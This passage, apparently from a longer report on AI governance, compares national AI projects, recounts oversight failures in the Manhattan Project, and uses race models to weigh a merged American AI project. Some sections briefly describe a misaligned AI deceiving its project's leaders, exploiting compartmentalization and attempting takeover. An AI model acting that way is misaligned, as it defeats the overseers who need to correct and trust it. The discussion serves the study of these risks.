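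The result is a plan for a separate frontier project with 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion) of state money. Of this, 3.9 trillion won would go to 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion won to training data (Nam 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*). The state would receive shares for its money, so that the public could benefit from any profits, and the companies would have to match its investment. One option is to put everything into a single new company. By comparison, the three teams left in the contest were due to share about 120 billion won of rented computing power over six months.

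The ministry says the project is for national security, especially defence against cyberattacks, and for solving problems that people have so far been unable to solve. Science Minister Bae Kyung-hoon also fears a widening gap between countries that have frontier AI and those that do not. But the project aims only to match the leading Chinese open-source models, not to overtake American companies, and its budget fits that aim. Even if each new chip did the work of ten H100s, the project would have less than 0.4% of the computing power that Berg and Ho projected for American buyers.

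South Korea would still have more than one developer. The original contest is due to produce two finalists in February 2027, a month before the frontier project starts. The finalists can join the project or keep building models for particular industries. Naver is leading a separate state-backed effort to build a cybersecurity model, according to The Korea Herald's *Naver Cloud selected for govt.-backed cybersecurity AI model project* (2026).

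That variety may not last. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University predicts that if the frontier project succeeds, companies and public institutions will use its model instead of the contest winners' (Lee 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*). A country can end up with one important model this way even if no one orders a merger.

### Britain, the European Union and India

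In June 2025, the British government set aside up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit to invest in British AI companies and help them get data and computing power. The unit supports several companies but does not run any of them. The government wants Britain to own some of the technology instead of buying all of it abroad, which is difficult because the country's strongest AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, already belongs to an American company.

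The European Union is spending more, mainly on buildings and chips. In February 2025, the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, announced a €20 billion fund for "AI gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each, ten times as many as South Korea's project. Governments and private investors would share the cost, and companies and scientists would use the centres to train their own models. The stated aims are to help European industry and reduce dependence on foreign technology.

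Von der Leyen compared the plan to a "CERN for AI", referring to the physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments run together. The comparison is loose, because CERN does research while a gigafactory provides computing power to researchers. Some researchers want Europe to build a joint AI research laboratory that is more like CERN. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, proposed one that it estimated would cost €30–35 billion in its first three years. Such a laboratory would be much closer to a centralized project than the gigafactories are, but European governments have not agreed to build one.

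India has spread its support most widely. In March 2024, its cabinet approved about 104 billion rupees ($1.25 billion) over five years for the IndiaAI Mission. The mission subsidizes computing power, and by September 2025 it had chosen 12 organizations to build Indian models, starting with the startup Sarvam AI. Officials want models that work well in India's many languages and do not depend on foreign companies. Dividing a small budget among 12 developers makes a frontier model unlikely, but it may suit that goal better than building one large system.

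Japan may be moving in South Korea's direction. In December 2025, Japanese newspapers reported that the government planned to give about 1 trillion yen over five years to a new AI company formed by SoftBank and other firms.

### How centralized is each of them?

The table puts the main cases on the five dimensions from the first section.

| Case | Number of projects | Ownership | Command | Secrecy | Access |
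| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China | At least seven rival developers | Mostly private, with a lot of state investment | Companies choose what to train, but the party can overrule them | Many weights are public; informal orders often are not | Wide at home and abroad |
| South Korea | Three contest teams, plus a pooled frontier project planned for 2027 | Private, with state shares planned in the frontier project | The ministry sets targets and picks the companies | Budgets are public; detailed contest scores are not | Meant for industry and public services |
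| Britain | Several companies | Private, with some state investment | Companies | Ordinary commercial secrecy | Companies decide |
| European Union | Several companies, with shared data centres planned | Private developers; public–private data centres | Companies and research groups | Ordinary commercial secrecy | Data centres open to companies and scientists |
| India | 12 state-supported developers | Mostly private | Developers, within goals the government sets | Ordinary commercial secrecy | Meant for wide public use |

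China is the most important case for the American debate. Its AI development is decentralized, even though its politics are centralized. A democracy that merged its AI companies to match China would be doing something China has not done. It might end up with fewer developers than China, though its courts and newspapers would still be much freer.

South Korea's plan illustrates that countries with few chips and little money have the strongest reason to pool them, since none of their companies could reach the frontier alone. That reason is much weaker in the United States, where several companies are already at the frontier. American restrictions may strengthen it in other countries. When Washington cut off foreigners' access to Fable and Mythos in June, it gave every ally a practical reason to want its own model.

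These national projects are unlikely to build the first AI capable of takeover, because most are trying to catch up. They could still affect how much authority such a system gained. A Korean ministry with a good domestic model could compare that model's advice with an American or Chinese model's, much as Tang suggested people do with their own AI assistants. The ministry would lose that protection if the government required every public body to use only the national model.

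## What happened to democratic oversight during the Manhattan Project and the Cold War?

The American atomic bomb is the clearest case of a democracy centralizing a technology to beat a rival. Physicists who had fled Europe feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first, and in 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Franklin Roosevelt. The Army took over the research in 1942 and put General Leslie Groves in charge. By February 1945, the Manhattan Project employed 120,000 people and had spent $1.2 billion. The United States kept its elections, courts and newspapers throughout the war, but hardly any elected officials, judges or reporters could look into the project.

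### Secrecy inside the project

Groves compartmentalized the project so that people learned only what they needed for their own jobs. He called compartmentalization "the very heart of security", and the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* describes how extensively he applied it. Engineers divided the plant blueprints so that no single sheet would reveal much. Managers spread orders for raw materials among several suppliers. Workers at one Tennessee plant heard a plausible but false account of what they were making.

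The physicist Leo Szilard told Congress after the war that this policy had delayed the bomb by 18 months, because people who each held part of an important idea could not discuss it with each other. Nobody can test that estimate, and Szilard hated the policy. His colleague James Franck conceded that the Army had needed to be strict, but thought the country had wasted a great deal of talent and time.

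Compartmentalization also left very few people able to judge the project as a whole. A chemist who knew about one process could not tell whether the project was wise or safe, and most of the people who could tell were responsible for finishing it. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, was somewhat freer. According to Wellerstein's *Documents from Restricted Data*, the laboratory's director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, sought a compromise between Groves's rule and the open exchange most scientists wanted.

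In June 1943, the Office of Censorship asked editors and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy or a list of elements that included uranium. Compliance was voluntary, but Army staff monitored about 370 newspapers and 70 magazines. Later that year, a *Washington Post* columnist reported that a Senate committee was about to investigate a half-billion-dollar project in Washington State. The censors had the story withdrawn before it spread widely.

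### Congress and the next president

The Army first paid for the bomb with money Congress had approved for other military engineering. By early 1944, the project needed at least $600 million for the next financial year, which was too much to hide without help. Secretary of War Henry Stimson and the government's chief science adviser, Vannevar Bush, briefed three leaders of the House in February and four senators in June. The seven, who came from both parties, promised to get the money approved without public discussion. The bill hid $800 million under the heading "expediting production", according to Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, an interview with the *New York Times* reporter Catie Edmondson. Edmondson read the floor debates and found no real argument about what the bill contained.

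A few members of Congress did ask questions. Representative Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican who visited Army sites at his own expense to look for waste, threatened in February 1945 to demand an investigation. Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson met with him and two colleagues and told them he did not know the nature of the project himself. Patterson wrote in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945) that he had already refused to answer several questions from the subcommittee considering the money. He recommended giving Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy Engel for the time being. In May, Engel and four other House members spent two days at the Tennessee site, guided by Groves, and came back convinced the Army had spent the money well.

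Congress therefore kept some ability to check for waste, but could not debate whether the country should build such a weapon or what it was for. This secrecy had a reasonable defence. The United States was at war, more than 500 legislators could not have kept the secret, and the seven who knew were elected leaders who could have refused. But those seven heard only from the project's supporters and had no experts of their own to consult.

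Harry Truman learned more about the project than most senators did. His committee on defence spending came across the plutonium plant at Pasco, Washington, and in June 1943 Secretary of War Henry Stimson telephoned to ask him not to investigate it. Truman agreed. A month later he wrote to a former senator that he had heard the plant would help to make a powerful explosive. The War Department refused to let the committee visit Pasco. Truman got no proper briefing as vice president, and learned what the project was only after Roosevelt died on April 12, 1945.

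A president could have legal command of the project and still depend on its managers for nearly everything he knew about it. Groves summarized the project in a memorandum to Stimson dated April 23, and the two men briefed Truman two days later, just over three months before the bombing of Hiroshima. Truman may never have fully understood what he was approving. In July, he wrote in his journal that the target would be "a purely military one" and that women and children would be spared. The historian Alex Wellerstein told the American Institute of Physics (AIP) that this entry persuaded him that nobody had briefed Truman in detail. Formal approval of the first test, code-named Trinity, is also hard to trace. Anders (1988), in *Who Approved the Trinity Test*, set out to show that Roosevelt or Truman had authorized it, but found no mention of this in the memoirs or published histories.

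### Scientists who objected

The project's scientists were the only large group with both the knowledge and the motive to object. In June 1945, a committee of seven at the Chicago laboratory, chaired by Franck, warned the government against using the bomb on Japan without notice. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed for international control of nuclear weapons, and proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island first. It also predicted that secrecy would protect the American lead for only a few years. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

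The report did get a limited hearing. Four senior scientists on the project, including Oppenheimer, considered the alternatives that month and told Stimson's advisers that they saw no acceptable substitute for military use. But Army censors also altered the text. They softened a statement that the decision should not be left "to military tacticians alone" and blacked out another sentence.

In July 1945, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945) asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused detailed, published terms of surrender. Sixty-nine colleagues signed it with Szilard. According to the Nuclear Museum, Szilard gave the petition to the physicist Arthur Compton, who sent it through Groves's deputy to Groves, who kept it until August. An assistant then filed it as secret, and neither Stimson nor Truman saw it. Someone later drew up lists that sorted the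 signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and recorded when many of them had left the project. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, infers that officials used the lists to punish people, though the lists do not prove it.

Nobody knows whether the petition would have changed Truman's mind. It failed as a check because the scientists were only authorized to send it to him through the official whose plans it opposed. In terms of the four steps of exposure, they noticed a problem but could not warn anyone able to act on it.

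### Why the work went on without a German bomb

The project began out of fear of a German bomb, which turned out to be mistaken. Late in the war, an American intelligence mission found that the German programme had never got beyond the laboratory and had foundered by mid-1942, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. In a comment on Wellerstein (2012), *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, Groves's biographer Stan Norris wrote that Groves accepted this by early December 1944 and tried to limit how many scientists found out, so that they would keep working.

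Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, left that month. He explains in *Rotblat Account* that he had joined only to deter Hitler. Security officers produced a file accusing him of spying. He showed that much of it was invented, but they still forbade him to tell colleagues why he was leaving, so his departure could not start an argument among those who stayed.

Rotblat later said that many scientists carried on because they wanted to see whether their calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He thought most were content to let other people decide how to use their work. He also recalled Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union.

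This is one man's account, published four decades later. Wellerstein reports the view of Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, that the British pushed Rotblat out because Groves was uneasy about foreign scientists. Whatever Rotblat's motives, the project had acquired new purposes and a large workforce by the time its first purpose disappeared. The Chicago committee had to answer the argument that Congress would want a return on its money. A national AI project founded on the belief that China was racing could likewise continue after officials learned that China was not.

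### Could a test ignite the atmosphere?

The project did carry out one serious review of a risk to the whole world. In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller calculated that a bomb might heat the air enough to fuse nuclei in it, which would release more heat and spread the reaction across the planet. Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, checked the calculation and found unjustified assumptions in it.

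Nitrogen fusion could spread through the atmosphere only if it added energy to the hot air faster than the air's electrons radiated it away. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote up the analysis in a report dated August 1946, a year after the first test. They deliberately assumed nitrogen was more reactive than they thought likely, and still found that the air would lose energy faster than it gained it. But they admitted that the argument was complex and lacked good experimental support, and they called for more work. The government kept the report secret until 1973, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*.

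A 1979 study with better methods confirmed their conclusion, ruling out a spreading reaction in the air or the oceans. The review probably worked because Los Alamos let its theorists argue with one another, and because they could settle most of the question with known physics.

The project's method for deciding how much risk to accept was much weaker. Compton reportedly told the writer Pearl Buck that he would have stopped if the chance of catastrophe had been greater than three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* questions how any meaningful calculation could have produced such a number. No legislature or outside scientist had a say in the threshold. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, later found no evidence that the scientists had raised the risk with American civilian leaders.

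Good physicists working in secret could also be badly wrong. In 1954, Los Alamos scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to release the energy of about 6 million tons of TNT. It released 15 million because they had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium. The fallout poisoned Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The danger of misaligned AI is much more like the lithium error than the nitrogen calculation, because nobody yet has a theory for predicting what a trained model will do.

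### Klaus Fuchs and the failure of secrecy

Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project despite the secrecy that kept Congress out. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee in the British team, learned a substantial part of the bomb's design at Los Alamos and passed it to Soviet agents, as did other spies there. Stalin's spies had told him more about the bomb than Truman knew as vice president. The National Counterintelligence Center acknowledges that the project's own agents did not discover the Los Alamos spying until after the war, and British authorities arrested Fuchs only in 1950.

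Secrecy still had some success. Investigators found no German or Japanese spying on the project, and Groves's staff broke up Soviet networks at Berkeley and Chicago. Historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union only a year or two. But guards and censors were little use against Fuchs, who had a security clearance and a reason to be in the building. Legislators were easier to exclude because they asked about the project openly. *The Prometheus Bomb* (Sullivan, 2016) remarks on the contrast between Fuchs's freedom and the ignorance of nearly all of Congress.

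### Oversight after the war

Once the bomb was public, Congress fought to regain control. The War Department favored the May–Johnson bill, which would have given sweeping powers to a part-time commission on which military officers could serve. Groves and Bush supported it, and Truman at first wanted it passed quickly. Many of the scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge, who could now lobby in public, campaigned against the bill and helped defeat it.

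The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the Atomic Energy Commission, led by five civilians whom the president chose and the Senate confirmed. It also created a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each house of Congress, and required the commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". The Senate held hearings on the first commissioners from January to March 1947, according to Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield*.

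The Act changed who commanded nuclear work much more than who owned it or how secret it was. The government kept a monopoly on the materials for bombs. Information about weapons was secret from the moment anyone thought of it, even if no official had classified it. The first chairman, David Lilienthal, tried to loosen these rules. Wellerstein attributes his failure largely to three shocks in 1949 and 1950: the first Soviet test, the argument over the hydrogen bomb, and the discovery that Fuchs was a spy.

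The Joint Committee had more power over the commission than most congressional committees have over the agencies they oversee, but its members became enthusiasts for nuclear weapons and nuclear power. They often pressed the commission to move faster, and other legislators lacked the clearances to argue with them. The commission had to both promote and regulate nuclear energy, and in the 1950s it repeatedly told people living near its Nevada test site that fallout would not harm them. Congress later corrected course. It split up the commission in 1974, abolished the committee in 1977 and agreed in 1990 to compensate people downwind of the tests, decades after the harm.

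### A rival laboratory inside the state

Teller and the physicist Ernest Lawrence thought Los Alamos was working too slowly on the hydrogen bomb and wanted a second laboratory. The commission's scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, resisted. The Joint Committee and the Air Force sided with Teller, and the laboratory opened at Livermore, California, in September 1952. Its first tests failed, but within a decade it had designed the warhead for the Polaris submarine missile.

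Livermore gave the government a second group of experts with access to the same secrets. The two laboratories came to review each other's designs, and each had a professional interest in finding the other's mistakes. They were much less useful as a check on nuclear policy, because both worked for the commission and needed its weapons budget. Competition also encouraged them to propose more kinds of bomb, and Teller campaigned against a ban on testing. Two state AI laboratories might likewise be good at finding flaws in each other's models but reluctant to report that neither model was safe enough to use.

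### The garrison state

In January 1941, the political scientist Harold Lasswell published an essay called *The Garrison State*. He suggested that constant danger of war, especially from the air, could put "specialists on violence" in charge of modern societies in place of businessmen and politicians. These rulers would direct the economy towards fighting, compel everyone to work and manage opinion through propaganda. Elections and legislatures might survive only as ceremonies. Lasswell considered this future probable but not certain, and hoped that describing it would help people avoid it.

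The United States did not become a garrison state during the Cold War, despite decades of danger. Aaron Friedberg's *In the Shadow of the Garrison State* (2000) attributes this mainly to Americans' long-standing distrust of central power. The Constitution gave Americans many ways to act on that distrust, and businesses and taxpayers had their own reasons to resist central power. Congress refused to require military training for all young men. President Dwight Eisenhower held down military spending to avoid higher taxes and deficits. The armed forces bought most of their weapons from private companies instead of expanding government arsenals. Friedberg argues that these limits also helped the United States win the Cold War, because the Soviet Union exhausted itself by making much heavier demands on its economy.

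Friedberg's account of the country as a whole is persuasive, and it is evidence against the idea that a long rivalry must make a democracy resemble its enemy. The nuclear programme fits his account less well, because the government owned the key materials, secrecy excluded most critics, and only the president could order the weapons' use. In *Bomb Power* (2010), Garry Wills argues that these arrangements permanently enlarged the presidency. Friedberg and Wills can both be right, since one programme can escape democratic control in a society that otherwise keeps it. The resistance Friedberg describes came from people who could see what the government wanted from them, such as a tax or a year of military service. A secret AI project funded mostly by investors would not require new taxes or military service.

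### How AI differs from the bomb

The "AI Manhattan Project" proposed today would start from a different position than the original. No atomic bomb industry existed in 1942, so the government could build one in secret from almost nothing. Private companies already lead in AI, and their shareholders, staff and competitors would notice a merger and might fight it. Many people outside the project would also know roughly how its models worked, at least at first. That knowledge would go out of date, and if the project hired most of the leading researchers, fewer people would be left outside to criticize it.

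The public also uses AI every day, whereas Engel had no direct experience of the atomic bomb. Complete secrecy is therefore much harder than it was for Groves. Public use is less of a safeguard if the project sells an older model and keeps a stronger one for itself.

The most important difference for AI takeover is that a bomb has no goals. Groves had to worry about accidents, thieves and disloyal people, but an AI project would also have to worry that the AI itself might be deceiving the people in charge. Compartmentalization could even backfire if the same model helped every team, because the model might see more of the whole project than any of the people the rules kept apart.

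The nearest wartime parallel is how Groves treated people he could not do without. In June 1943, an Army investigator reported that Oppenheimer might still have ties to the Communist Party. Groves ordered his staff to clear Oppenheimer anyway, because he was "absolutely essential to the project". He later admitted that an agency responsible only for security would have refused. Groves appears to have been right about Oppenheimer, but the official who most needed the work done also decided whether to trust the person doing it. The head of an AI project would be similarly tempted to overlook warnings about a model that did most of the research.

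Groves at least expected that others could revisit such decisions. In November 1946, he wrote to Lilienthal that he had cleared other people despite "considerable doubt" about their loyalty, and recommended that the new commission consider removing them. A government that had trusted a misaligned AI in this way might not be able to reverse its decision.

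## Would one project be less likely than several to build a misaligned AI?

The Manhattan Project had no American competitors, but fear of a German bomb still made it hurry. Similarly, a merger of American AI companies would end the competition among them but not the competition with China. How the merger would affect the chance of building a misaligned AI depends on how much pressure to hurry comes from each rivalry and on how China responds.

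### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this pressure as a game in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a number μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. If that team chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working as intended and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

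A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival. A team with enmity 0 does not care who wins, while a team with enmity 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would want to change its own choice given what the others are doing. In the simplest version, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Suppose all n teams have safety level s and enmity e, and one of them cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε.

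- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains ε × s × e/μ.
- It had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in those cases its AI is now slightly more dangerous, so it loses ε/n.

In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, which gives:

s = μ/(e × n)

risk of disaster = 1 − μ/(e × n)

A large μ means skill matters much more than risk-taking. If μ is at least e × n, every team chooses complete safety and the risk is zero.

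### What happens when two of three teams merge

Suppose that two American companies and one Chinese company are racing, with μ = 1 and enmity at 0.6. Enmity times the number of teams is 1.8, so the risk is 1 − 1/1.8, or 44%. If the American companies merge and enmity stays the same, the product falls to 1.2 and the risk to 17%.

But the merger might alarm China and make both sides more hostile. If enmity rises to 0.9, the product is 1.8 again and the risk returns to 44%. In this version of the model, going from three teams to two has no benefit if enmity rises by half, and does harm if enmity rises further. If enmity starts above two-thirds, the merger always helps, because a rise of half would take enmity past 1, the highest value the model allows.

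Armstrong and colleagues also solved the game for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these risks for the same example:

| Whose capability each team knows | Three teams, enmity 0.6 | Two teams, enmity 0.6 | Two teams, enmity 0.9 | Enmity that cancels the merger's benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's | 44% | 17% | 44% | 0.90 |
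| Only its own | 66% | 58% | 65% | 0.96 |
| Everyone's | 59% | 48% | 63% | 0.82 |

The merger helps much less when teams know more about one another. AI companies know quite a lot about one another because they can test each other's public models, so the bottom row is probably the most realistic for now.

The model gives every pair of teams the same enmity, which makes merging look better than it should. American companies probably mind losing to each other less than they would mind losing to China. Suppose enmity is 0.3 between the two American companies and 0.9 between each of them and the Chinese one. Merging the American companies removes the mildest rivalry and leaves one with an enmity of 0.9. Armstrong and colleagues did not solve this case, but with these figures the simplest version of their model gives a risk of about 51% before the merger and 44% after it. The merger still reduces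 the risk, but by 7 percentage points instead of 28.

These percentages are not forecasts. The model assumes that any team can build a safe AI by going slowly enough, and nobody knows whether that is true. It also assumes that the merged team gains no advantage from pooling its chips and staff. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of the race between the United States and China, makes a similar simplification by treating the two countries as identical.

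There is a little experimental evidence that rivalry matters. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe development and a faster, unsafe kind. The maximum risk from unsafe development was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, but the planned comparison found no clear effect of the risk level. Early habits, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind mattered more. Each participant had only one opponent, so a single rival was enough to produce unsafe choices. A merger that leaves China as a rival might therefore not remove the pressure to develop AI unsafely, though a game between volunteers is limited evidence of how a government would decide.

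### Could rules slow the race without a merger?

A government that wants less racing could also regulate the companies without merging them. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) provides a model for comparing the two approaches. Each company divides its computing power among customers, research that makes AI more capable, and safety research. Safety knowledge builds up month by month, so slower progress leaves more time to learn. A company that arrives early has a better chance of winning a large commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company ruins all of them, so each company gains from its own speed while its competitors share the danger.

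The model covers the period from when AI can automate software engineering for AI research until it surpasses human scientists in every field. The 75% chance of catastrophe with three companies comes from another group's scenario, and Gan treats it as the upper end of a range, so comparisons between the probabilities are more useful than the probabilities themselves.

| Arrangement | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
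| --- | --- | --- |
| Four or five companies racing | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three companies racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Two companies racing | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Best common limit on research that delays progress by at most a year | 30 months | 47% |
| Best common limit with no maximum delay | 69 months | 6% |

Merging two of the three companies lowers the risk a lot here, but a common limit with a maximum delay of one year lowers it slightly more. Requiring all three companies to spend 25% of their computing power on safety research instead of 5% would work about as well as the merger. It would lower the risk to about 54%, even though the companies would respond by racing faster.

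The United States has no such limit. On September 29, 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. Gan does not expect the accord to slow the race, because it lets each company choose its own speed.

The model leaves out foreign competitors, which makes a domestic limit look easier to accept than it would be. If American companies slowed down for five years, a Chinese company might overtake them. A merged project that slowed down would face the same risk, so the omission does not favour merging.

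Two companies might slow down even without a regulator. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies racing against a safety threshold that rises steadily as safety research improves. The leader can race some distance beyond the threshold and then pause until either safety research or its rival catches up. According to Gan, who discusses this model, the companies will not race endlessly if the risk of disaster is high, but they will if it is low. Slowing down also becomes harder if the companies hide their capabilities.

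Armstrong and colleagues found that secrecy makes an AI race safer. In their model, the race is safest when teams know nothing about each other's capabilities or their own. This result probably depends on each team choosing its safety level only once, whereas companies that can watch each other for years can reward restraint. If that is right, a secret national project would make it harder for the United States and China to slow down together.

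### How many chances are there to make a mistake?

Armstrong and colleagues consider only the first AI, but a misaligned AI that arrives second or third could also attempt a takeover. One reader of Forethought's research note on a single Western project compared each AGI project to drawing a ball from an urn that contains both aligned and misaligned AIs. In this analogy, more projects mean more chances of drawing a misaligned AI, even if none of them rushes.

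If each project has a 5% chance of producing a misaligned AI, two American projects and a Chinese one have a 14% chance of producing at least one (1 − 0.95³). If the American projects merge, the chance falls to about 10% (1 − 0.95²).

This assumes that the projects fail independently. If they all use similar training methods and a single flaw in those methods causes the misalignment, the chance is 5% whether there are two projects or ten. A merged project might also train as many dangerous models as the separate companies would have, which would give it as many chances to build a misaligned one.

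Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, who wrote the note, replied that more projects also mean more attempts to solve alignment. One responsible company could share a solution with everyone, or show by experiment that ordinary training produces AI that seeks power. They would rather have five projects, two of which had solved the problem, than one project with a two-in-five chance of having solved it.

The reader doubted that companies would hand such valuable secrets to competitors, and had seen little sharing of practically useful safety research over the previous year. One author conceded that the balance could reverse once AI is superhuman and can design world-ending weapons. This is a large concession because an AI capable of takeover might well be that powerful.

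### Would a merger increase the American lead?

Because a large lead gives a country time to pause, Forethought points out, speeding up American AI development could reduce racing.

In the version of Armstrong and colleagues' model where every team knows every team's capability, the leading team's safety level equals its lead over the runner-up divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 0.9, a lead of 0.45 gives a safety level of 0.5, so the risk is 50%. A merger that increased the lead to 0.6 would lower the risk to 33%, while one that reduced the lead to 0.3 would raise it to 67%.

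Pooling American AI chips would tend to increase the United States' lead over China. But Forethought thinks a merged project would be more bureaucratic and less inventive, and that China might respond by merging its own developers or blockading Taiwan. China had not publicly merged its developers by December 2026, so it could still do so. It might also complete a merger faster than the United States, which would shrink the American lead.

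The lead also depends on security, because a thief who copies the model weights catches up at once. A reader of the note assumed that a spy would have a 50% chance of stealing the weights from one central project, or a 33% chance of stealing them from each of three companies. If the three attempts were independent, the spy would have a 70% chance of succeeding at least once.

The authors replied that a merged project might be much bigger than the companies it replaced. If three companies had 100 staff each, a spy could try to recruit any of 300 people, compared with 1,000 at a national project of that size. They also thought the government could protect two to five projects to a high standard.

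A merger would probably do more to prevent theft by criminals and small states than theft by China. China has the best spies of the likely thieves, and an American national project would give it a stronger reason to use them.

### Would bureaucracy make AI safer?

In a reply to Forethought's note, the researcher John Wentworth argued that a merger would probably slow progress massively. He did not count the Manhattan Project as evidence against this, because there had been hardly any Western bomb research to centralize. He pointed instead to nuclear fusion. Many groups were working on fusion in the 1960s and learning quickly, but then one faction won most of the government funding for ever larger versions of a single reactor design, and progress became very slow.

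Another reader answered that fusion had to wait for better magnets, materials and electronics, and that the difficulty may have led to centralization rather than resulted from it. The fusion example is therefore weak evidence, though a single AI project would plausibly back one approach too heavily.

Slower progress could reduce the risk by giving researchers more time to solve alignment. In Gan's model, the effect depends heavily on how they use that time. A year of safety research at the usual level cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. But if safety knowledge stops growing, delay increases the risk, because people spend longer living with AI models that are already dangerous.

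Security clearances, procurement rules and committees would slow the dangerous work, but they could also delay the safety team's access to models and computing power. Forethought's note opposes this kind of untargeted delay because it makes a project less competent when competence matters a great deal. A delay that affects only the United States would also reduce its lead over China, and once the lead was small enough, officials might cut safety work to speed up. A deliberate limit on the most dangerous training runs would be a much better way to gain time.

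### Is a race to superintelligence self-defeating?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence are also reasons not to start one. People who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive strategic advantage, and that states understand this and care above all about survival. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions and infer three dangers from them.

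**War.** If American superintelligence could disable China's nuclear deterrent, China would have a reason to attack American data centres before the project was finished.

An AI that could defeat every other country's armed forces and AI systems would probably have improved very quickly, since slower progress would let other countries keep up. Such quick progress would leave its developers little time to work out how to control it.

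**Concentration of power.** Whoever controlled such an AI would have the same advantage over other Americans as over China.

They conclude that both countries should prefer a world in which neither races, and illustrate this with a payoff table. Each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each country should therefore do whatever it expects the other to do. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma.

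With these payoffs, if p is the chance that the other country holds back, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). Holding back is better whenever p is above 1/9, so each country would need only about 11% confidence that the other will hold back. This fits Katzke and Futerman's claim that inspections could be far from perfect and still prevent a race.

However, in another example from the same paper, holding back requires far more trust. The United States is about to build superintelligence and believes it has a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it believes there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control. Katzke and Futerman accept that the United States would go ahead. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would not build superintelligence.

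The examples differ because they assume different levels of danger. In the payoff table, even a country that races alone and wins gets only 2 out of 10. In the second example, the winner has a 90% chance of keeping control. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, but their conclusion depends on it. They could reply that war and dictatorship add to the danger and could easily bring the total well above 10%. That is plausible, but people who favour racing may judge the risks to be smaller.

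Rendall and colleagues also use the second example to warn that a government in a race could accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if its officials thought falling behind would be worse.

Katzke and Futerman's argument, even if correct, is against racing rather than merging. A government could merge its AI companies to slow them down, although most Americans who propose a merger want to go faster.

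### Would one project be easier to stop?

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a possible American national project. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built soon to escape human control by default. In their scenario, the government takes increasing control of AI development by merging the AI companies or backing one of them. The project uses AI to automate AI research and aims for an advantage large enough for the United States to control AI development worldwide.

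They list seven ways this could fail, including too small a lead, war, misaligned AI and a power grab by the project's own leaders. They also compare its risks with those of leaving private companies lightly regulated:

| Risk | National project | Lightly regulated companies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss of control | High | High |
| Misuse by criminals or terrorists | Low | High |
| War | High | Medium |
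| Lasting authoritarian rule or other bad values | High | Medium |

These ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgements, and a three-point scale can hide large differences. Still, they are among the people most worried about misaligned AI, and they don't think a national project would lower that risk enough to change its rating. They argue that a rushed project would have time to notice and solve only the easiest safety problems.

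They do see one important advantage in having fewer developers to coordinate if the government later wanted to slow down or halt AI development. The project could even switch to designing the technology needed to enforce a worldwide halt.

If one of three competing companies notices that its new model behaves deceptively, it has to decide whether to stop and investigate while the other two carry on. A single project can stop without losing ground to a domestic competitor. But a government with authority over several companies could order them all to stop at the same time. The Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic worked within a day, though nobody has tested whether such an order could halt training.

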